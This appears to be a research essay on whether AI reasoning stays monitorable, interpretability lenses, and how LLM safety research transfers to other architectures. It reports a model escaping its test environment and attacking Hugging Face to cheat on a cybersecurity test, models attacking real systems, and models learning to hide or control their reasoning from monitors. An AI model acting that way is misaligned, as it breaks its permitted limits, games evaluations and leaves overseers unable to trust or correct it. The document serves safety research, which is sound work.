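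In October 2025, the written reasoning of leading models was still very easy to follow. For *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had an LLM grade chains of thought from zero to four on whether a person could understand them and whether they contained every step needed to reach the answer. The chains of thought came from hard questions that the models had answered correctly. As percentages, the five models' average scores ranged from 97 to 99.9 for clarity and from 95 to 99 for completeness. But the study measured how models reason by default and did not test whether a model could hide something on purpose.

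### How readable reasoning could disappear

Korbak and colleagues called this opportunity "fragile" and described four ways of losing it:

- Developers could expand reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers, which gives a model no reason to keep its notes readable.
- They could reward reasoning that looks good, which might teach the model to write acceptable reasons instead of its real ones.
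- They could reward only the final answer, but still influence the reasoning because the same weights produce both.
- They could adopt an architecture that reasons in internal numbers instead of words.

Only the last of these changes the architecture, and the second has already happened by accident. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, some of the automated graders OpenAI used to train recent models could see the models' chains of thought. Anthropic made the same mistake with several models. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not damaged monitorability, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis. Still, the mistake could have weakened an important safeguard without anyone intending it.

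GPT-6 Astra's reported use of looping caused much more alarm. Hashim quotes Ryan Greenblatt as saying that this, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date." The step may be small, but some researchers wanted companies never to give up readable reasoning for better performance, because one exception makes the next easier to justify.

Ordinary progress may matter more than looping. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI studied two warning signs: how well a model can solve problems without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control what its written reasoning looks like. They found that better pretraining and some architecture changes improved the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase the second. They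 conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent, though they call both measures imperfect.

Wang, Low and colleagues measured the quality of pretraining by perplexity, which shows how uncertain a model is about the next token:

perplexity = e^loss

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is when it predicts the next token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens. Developers build larger training runs largely to lower this number. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, the pseudonymous researcher draganover (2026) collected evidence that models with lower perplexity consistently do better without written reasoning. If that relationship holds, a company could keep the transformer, keep training on human text and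 still gradually lose the ability to monitor its models. Lower perplexity may not be the cause, since developers usually improve several things at once, but the correlation is already a reason to measure hidden reasoning in every new model, not only those with unusual designs.

These results are less reassuring than earlier ones. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their chains of thought, and that more training after pretraining made them worse at it. By November, its researchers had found that reinforcement learning could make them better at it. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute likewise report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, in some respects faster than the team had expected.

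### Training models to stay readable

Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. The idea comes from information theory:

information gained = uncertainty before reading the reasoning − uncertainty after reading it

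Suppose a reader who sees only the question thinks a model is equally likely to give a safe or an unsafe answer, which is one bit of uncertainty. If the model's reasoning shifts the odds to 90 to 10, about 0.47 bits remain, so the reader has gained about 0.53 bits. Reasoning that left the odds at 50 to 50 would provide no information. Because the method does not reward the model for satisfying a monitor, it avoids teaching the model to fool one.

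*Monitorability Is Trainable* tests the method on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, for example because training had compressed it. Monitoring improved for all three. But reasoning can be informative and still unreadable, as an encrypted message is to anyone without the key. The paper treats readability as a separate problem and leaves open whether the gains would survive further training.

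*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) is unusually open about its architectural assumption. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. If it is to rest on monitoring, the paper says, the most advanced AIs "have to keep looking like LLMs with monitorable chains-of-thought." The paper also calls for tests of what models can do without written reasoning, suggests training a second model to translate reasoning that people can no longer read, and links to prediction markets on whether its assumptions will hold. Readers can therefore see what would make the plan fail, which is what Dewar wanted from planners.

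### Reading a model's internal activity

If a model stops writing down its reasoning, overseers could try to read the numbers inside the network. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at a full explanation of how models work internally. It now puts more effort into work that could improve safety within about 18 months, according to Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

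Lindsey writes that concern about the decline of readable reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its thinking. Another of Lindsey's reasons for using these monitors is that Anthropic needs to know what its models were "thinking" when they broke rules, including in recent cases where they attacked real computer systems.

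The Jacobian lens, one of the team's tools, illustrates the assumptions involved. A Jacobian is a table of how much a slight change to each number in one set changes each number in another. The researchers average many of these tables and use the result to translate a layer's internal numbers into the concepts they represent, expressed as tokens. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present, as a preliminary result, an improved version that works mostly by discarding groups of internal patterns that give poor readings.

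The lens does not need a chain of thought, so it could keep working when a model reasons silently. But it relies on one fixed translation for each layer being accurate enough, and on tokens being able to express the important concepts. Using it also requires access to the model's internal numbers, which companies rarely give to outsiders. And people find it harder to check a translation than to read a sentence the model wrote itself.

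Researchers fit the lens to a particular set of weights, so continued learning could also make it unreliable. If the office agent updated itself every week, its internal numbers could gradually change meaning while the lens still translated them the old way. The developer would have to recheck the lens and repeat the tests after each update.

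## Which safety research would carry over to a different kind of AI

If a different kind of AI replaced LLMs altogether, the tools built to monitor LLMs might not work on it, and the research behind those tools could lose much of its value. People who do or fund safety research therefore have to guess how much of it would still be useful.

### Horses, cars and two ways to waste an effort

In 2018 the computer scientist Jon Gauthier left an AI safety workshop unsure how to value much of the field's work. He meant research on systems somewhat more powerful than those of the day, such as ways to reward them correctly or keep them from causing side effects. Many researchers hoped their solutions would later help with superintelligence. Gauthier objected that the technology might change first, and compared the researchers to a city engineer in the 1890s.

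New York then had more than 100,000 horses. Their manure dried into dust or washed into ground-floor apartments, and flies spread typhoid. A growing city could not give up its horses, so a sensible engineer would have looked for better ways to remove the waste. Then trolleys and cars replaced the horses, and the problem disappeared.

A change of technology can make today's problem irrelevant, as cars did with horse manure, or leave the problem in place but make today's solution useless. Runaway horses injured pedestrians, and cars still do, but airbags and stop lights look nothing like the methods people used to prevent accidents with horses. Cars also brought new dangers, such as exhaust fumes, that Gauthier thinks nobody could have foreseen when people relied on horses.

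The example has limits. New Yorkers lived with horses for decades, so clearing the streets was worthwhile even though cars later made it unnecessary. Safety work on LLMs could likewise be worthwhile if LLMs cause serious harm before anything replaces them. Some solutions also remained in use after cars replaced horses, including paved streets and rules about which side of the road to use. And LLMs, unlike horses, may help to design their successors.

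### Gauthier's list after eight years

Gauthier listed features of machine learning that safety researchers took for granted, and predicted that most would probably be obsolete "within decades". Most of them remain eight years later.

| Feature in 2018 | Leading systems in late 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Developers train a system first and release it afterward | Weights still stay fixed after release, though agents keep notes | Mostly held |
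| Reinforcement learning, with decisions in separate steps | Central to training reasoning models and agents | Held |
| Training data comes at random from an unchanging source | True of most pretraining, but an agent's training data changes as its behavior does | Weakened |
| An agent chooses from a fixed set of actions | Models choose from a fixed set of tokens, but can combine them into almost any command | Held in form |
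| The designer specifies what each action does | Agents write and run programs whose effects nobody listed in advance | Gone |
| Gradient-based learning, which makes many small adjustments that reduce error | Used for all leading models | Held |
| Parametric models, which have a set number of adjustable values | Still standard, sometimes with a database attached | Held |
| Separate tasks or objectives | One model does thousands of kinds of work, though reinforcement learning still scores separate tasks | Mostly gone |
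| Probability as the framework for learning | LLMs still learn to assign probabilities to the next token | Held |

This is weak evidence against Gauthier. Suppose each feature had an even chance of lasting 20 years and was equally likely to end in any year. Its chance of lasting eight years would be 0.5^(8/20), or about 76 percent, so we would expect about two of the nine to be gone by now, and two are. But the same result would be unsurprising if the other seven features lasted for a century.

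The list was also a poor guide to which safety research would stay useful. Most of its features survived the rise of LLMs, yet LLMs changed the field a great deal. Gauthier mentions small grid-like worlds that researchers built in 2017 to check whether reinforcement learning agents behaved safely. Someone checking the safety of an office agent today would learn little from them, even though developers still use reinforcement learning.

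The problems that older safety research identified have stayed relevant longer than its test environments. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) listed five ways that machine learning systems could cause accidents, including harmful side effects and reward hacking. Both remain problems for LLM agents. The safety researcher Tim Hua describes how an OpenAI system got out of its closed test environment in 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on a cybersecurity test. No one could have predicted the details from the 2016 list, but it would have helped someone recognize the problem.

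### The case for working on systems we can foresee

In 2016 the researcher Paul Christiano had already made the opposite argument. He used "prosaic AGI" for an AGI built without fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. He thought that the chance of developers building one was at least 10 percent, and that nobody knew how to make such a system pursue human interests. He argued that if researchers could do no useful work on the problem in advance, they would be in trouble when prosaic AGI arrived.

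Christiano also put a limit on how much researchers could gain by waiting to learn the design. Suppose each possible design needs a completely different safety method, and the likeliest one has a 25 percent chance. Work on that design today then has a 25 percent chance of being useful, so an hour of work after the design is known is worth at most four hours now. In general, the limit is

largest possible gain from waiting = 1 ÷ probability of the likeliest design

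If researchers have eight years before the design is known and one year afterward, starting early gives them two years of useful work on average, compared with one if they wait. This assumes that they can make progress without knowing the design's details, which Christiano thought was true of the methods people were proposing then.

He added that safety work might be about ten times as valuable if powerful AI came within 15 years as if it came later, and that an early arrival made prosaic AGI more likely. He also expected any other kind of AGI to share some techniques with the AI systems of that time.

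Google DeepMind uses similar reasoning in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) and states its assumption unusually clearly. It assumes that the current paradigm will continue, partly because a rival paradigm would have to overcome a large lead in money and expertise. If progress stalls, the plan becomes less relevant, but there is also much less danger. If a new paradigm takes over, DeepMind says it will have to "fundamentally reconsider" its approach.

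DeepMind defines the current paradigm broadly, as learning and search that improve with more computation and data. Its two examples of alternatives are systems that hardly learn at all and digital copies of human brains. LeCun's world models could fit the definition, and Byrnes's brain-like system could mostly fit it too, although it would need very little computation. The broad definition makes it more likely that the current paradigm will last, as DeepMind assumes, but it doesn't guarantee that every method in DeepMind's plan would work on every system the definition covers.

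Christiano's prediction has done well so far. In *What just happened?* (2026), Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, says that AGI is now much closer and that nobody has learned anything fundamentally new about intelligence on the way. *Have we already lost?* (2026) finds that practical, experimental safety work has gone further than some people expected.

Ngo is much more critical of what the work led to. Christiano and other safety researchers at OpenAI developed ways to train LLMs on human ratings, which also made the models better products. People preferred the answers of one model trained this way to those of a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. Ngo thinks this research helped make ChatGPT possible and so sped up the whole industry, while Christiano has argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect without it. Whoever is right, research that improves current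 systems risks speeding up AI development, which a purely theoretical project usually avoids.

### Tests, tools and experiments that could transfer directly

Hua examined a narrower version of Gauthier's question in a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. Hua planned to work on LLMs and wanted to check that this would be worthwhile, so he asked whether research on them would still reduce the risk of catastrophe if the first AI able to take over were something else. He assumed that the new system would be at least as capable as today's LLMs but not vastly superhuman, and that people could train it to do particular things.

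Behavioral tests are the simplest case. Hua says that researchers could run existing tests for dangerous abilities or deception on a new kind of AI without changing the tests or the software that runs them.

Experiments could also be reused on a new kind of AI, even if their earlier results did not carry over. In one study, researchers gave an LLM a hidden goal and challenged other teams to find it. Researchers could train a new system in the same way and see whether the same methods exposed the goal. This would require time between the first capable version and a dangerous one, which Greenblatt expects and Byrnes does not.

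It is harder to predict whether interpretability research would carry over. Many of its tools break a model's internal numbers into thousands of patterns, called features, with only a few active at once. Hua expects this approach to work on other kinds of AI because any general system needs only a little of its knowledge for a given task. Different systems that learn about the same world may also form similar concepts.

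State-space models such as Mamba offer an early test of whether findings about transformers carry over to other architectures. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) found that most features in Mamba resembled features in a transformer. The two models also used similar mechanisms to continue a repeated pattern, except that Mamba stored information about each token one position later.

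A newer study reports almost perfect agreement, but its figures are less impressive than they look. Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a small Mamba model and a small transformer on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. They paired each of 12,288 Mamba features with the closest of 32,768 transformer features, using the score

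overlap = tokens where both features are active ÷ tokens where at least one is active

Nagaraj and colleagues counted 99.98 percent of the Mamba features as aligned because their scores were above 0.35. But the highest score was only 0.41, and they chose the cutoff after seeing the data. Two unrelated features each active on half the tokens would score 0.33 by chance, while two active on 1 percent would score about 0.005, so interpreting the scores depends heavily on how often the features were active. They acknowledge that they still need a comparison with random pairs.

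Similar features in two architectures also don't guarantee that interpretability tools will be useful for both. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have adapted several transformer methods to state-space models with varying success. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) notes that interpretability research has brought few practical improvements to state-space models. Many interpretability studies judge a model by the next token it predicts, such as "yes" or "no" to a harmful request. This doesn't work directly for a diffusion model that fills in many tokens at once.

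A safety problem can persist in a new architecture but need a different solution, as safety training for diffusion models shows. In *Where to Start Alignment?*, Xie, Song and Luo (2025) found that the middle of a diffusion model's answer mattered more for safety than the beginning, so they used reinforcement learning to make the middle a refusal. This held up better against eight kinds of attack. They could reuse the general method, but they had to find out where to apply it. Hybrid models that include state-space layers also need some new defenses, because their running summaries are open to attacks that do not affect pure transformers (*CLASP*, 2026).

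These are all still language models. If adapting the same kind of training to a diffusion model takes new research, adapting it to a system that learned mainly from video or its own experience would probably take more.

### Help from LLMs, and three reasons for doubt

Safety research on LLMs could also help indirectly, if LLMs do much of the work of building their successors. An LLM with bad goals might sabotage that work or pass its goals on to the new system. A trustworthy one could help train, test and monitor the successor. It would have to make a real effort even when nobody could easily check the results, and report its failures.

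This benefit holds even if the two systems have nothing in common, so it is the strongest reason to expect LLM research to keep its value after a large change. But if fifteen people find a new method with little help from AI, making LLMs trustworthy will have had little effect on what they build.

Hua gives three reasons why research on LLMs might help less than expected. First, some of it depends on peculiarities of LLMs, most clearly research that relies on reading the chain of thought. Second, a new system might generalize from its training differently than LLMs do. A questionnaire that reliably detects flattery in LLMs could then reveal nothing about the new system, even if researchers could reuse it unchanged. Third, better-aligned LLMs may also be better at capabilities research, which would bring the new system sooner.

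Optimism about alignment may not carry over either. *The LLM Paradigm Is Well-Suited For Alignment* points out that LLMs learn to talk and absorb human values long before they could take over. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* reports that its author has become more hopeful over the past five years, mainly because of properties of LLMs. A system that learned to plan before it learned to talk would lack some of these advantages.

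### Research meant to apply to any design

Agent foundations research tries to avoid the problem by studying agents in general. Researchers ask, for example, how an agent should reason about a world that contains itself, or what would make an agent accept correction. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, is best known for this work. In 2015, Nate Soares of MIRI described its guiding question as what people still couldn't solve if the challenge were much simpler.

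The main objection to such work is that it is hard to test. Even a correct theorem about an ideal reasoner may reveal little about a trained network, because the network may not satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Researchers may spend years on a theory before learning whether it applies to anything. Calculations like Gallow's can check only some of the claims.

MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* describes a second research agenda, which MIRI started in 2016 in case advanced systems turn out to resemble current machine learning. Ngo would combine the two approaches by using a better theory of agents to align neural networks that companies build without such a theory.

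Like theory, AI control depends little on architecture. It is the study of how measures such as restricted permissions and independent monitoring can prevent harm from a system that may be working against its operators. One commenter on Hua's post points out that much of this work requires only that the AI be a program running on a computer.

| Research | What it needs to be true of a new system | Can researchers test it now? |
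|---|---|---|
| Reading the chain of thought | It reasons in text | Yes |
| Interpretability | Its internal numbers have a structure people can interpret | Yes, including on some other architectures |
| Behavioral tests | Its behavior in tests predicts its behavior in use | Yes, but only on existing systems |
| AI control | Its operators can restrict and watch it | Yes, by having people or models try to defeat the controls |
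| Agent foundations | It pursues goals in a way the theory describes | Rarely |

The table suggests that researchers don't always have to choose between testable research and lasting research, because control work can be both.

### How a funder might divide the money

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano says he would value safety research by asking how much of the future people expect to lose through alignment failures, and how far extra effort would reduce that loss. A funder unsure about architecture has to ask the second question separately for a future in which the first dangerous AI is an LLM and for one in which it is not.

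Let p be the chance that it is an LLM, and count the benefit of $1 million of LLM research in that case as 1. If the AI is something else, a fraction t of the benefit remains. Research meant for any design has a benefit of g in both cases. Then

value of LLM research = p + (1 − p)t

value of general research = g

LLM research is better when p is greater than (g − t)/(1 − t). Suppose general research is 40 percent as useful as LLM research that fits the system, so g is 0.4. If nothing transfers, p must be above 40 percent. If 20 percent transfers, p only has to be above 25 percent, and if 40 percent transfers, LLM research is at least as good at any p. A funder who is confident that LLMs will be replaced could therefore still have good reason to support research on them.

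The calculation treats every million dollars as equally useful, but the first million in a neglected field usually does more than the hundredth. Suppose the value of the next million falls with the square root of the amount already spent. With p at 50 percent and t at 20 percent, LLM research is worth 0.6 before this adjustment. If it already has $100 million and general research has $4 million, the next million is worth

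0.6 ÷ √100 = 0.06 for LLM research

0.4 ÷ √4 = 0.20 for general research

The funder should support general research until it has about $44 million, when the two become equal. But if g is 0.1, general research is worth only 0.05 and already has slightly too much money. These numbers are invented, but they show why it matters that agent foundations is hard to test. The best decision depends on whether g is 0.4 or 0.1, and a funder cannot easily tell which it is.

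Christiano once made a similar choice as a funder, despite arguing that prosaic AI should be the field's largest focus. His undated *AI alignment topics* describes what he wanted to fund. He expected the money to go to topics outside the usual machine learning paradigms or to researchers with unusual backgrounds, since research that looked like ordinary machine learning could more easily find support elsewhere.

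A funder might also try to change p. *When capabilities work is the safe bet* argues that someone who thinks LLMs are unusually easy to align could reasonably help them reach superintelligence before a more dangerous kind of AI does. It describes the numbers in its example as arbitrary. Ngo's history gives a reason for more caution, because people at AI companies repeatedly found safety arguments for work they already wanted to do.

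Measuring t would be safer than trying to change p. A funder could pay researchers to repeat important LLM safety experiments on state-space models, diffusion models and small world models, and publish which results hold. Barez and colleagues also want researchers to find out which interpretability findings depend on architecture. These experiments could not show what would happen with a brain-like system, since nobody has built one. But if a method fails on a diffusion model, a funder has little reason to expect it to work on a system that differs even more from today's LLMs.
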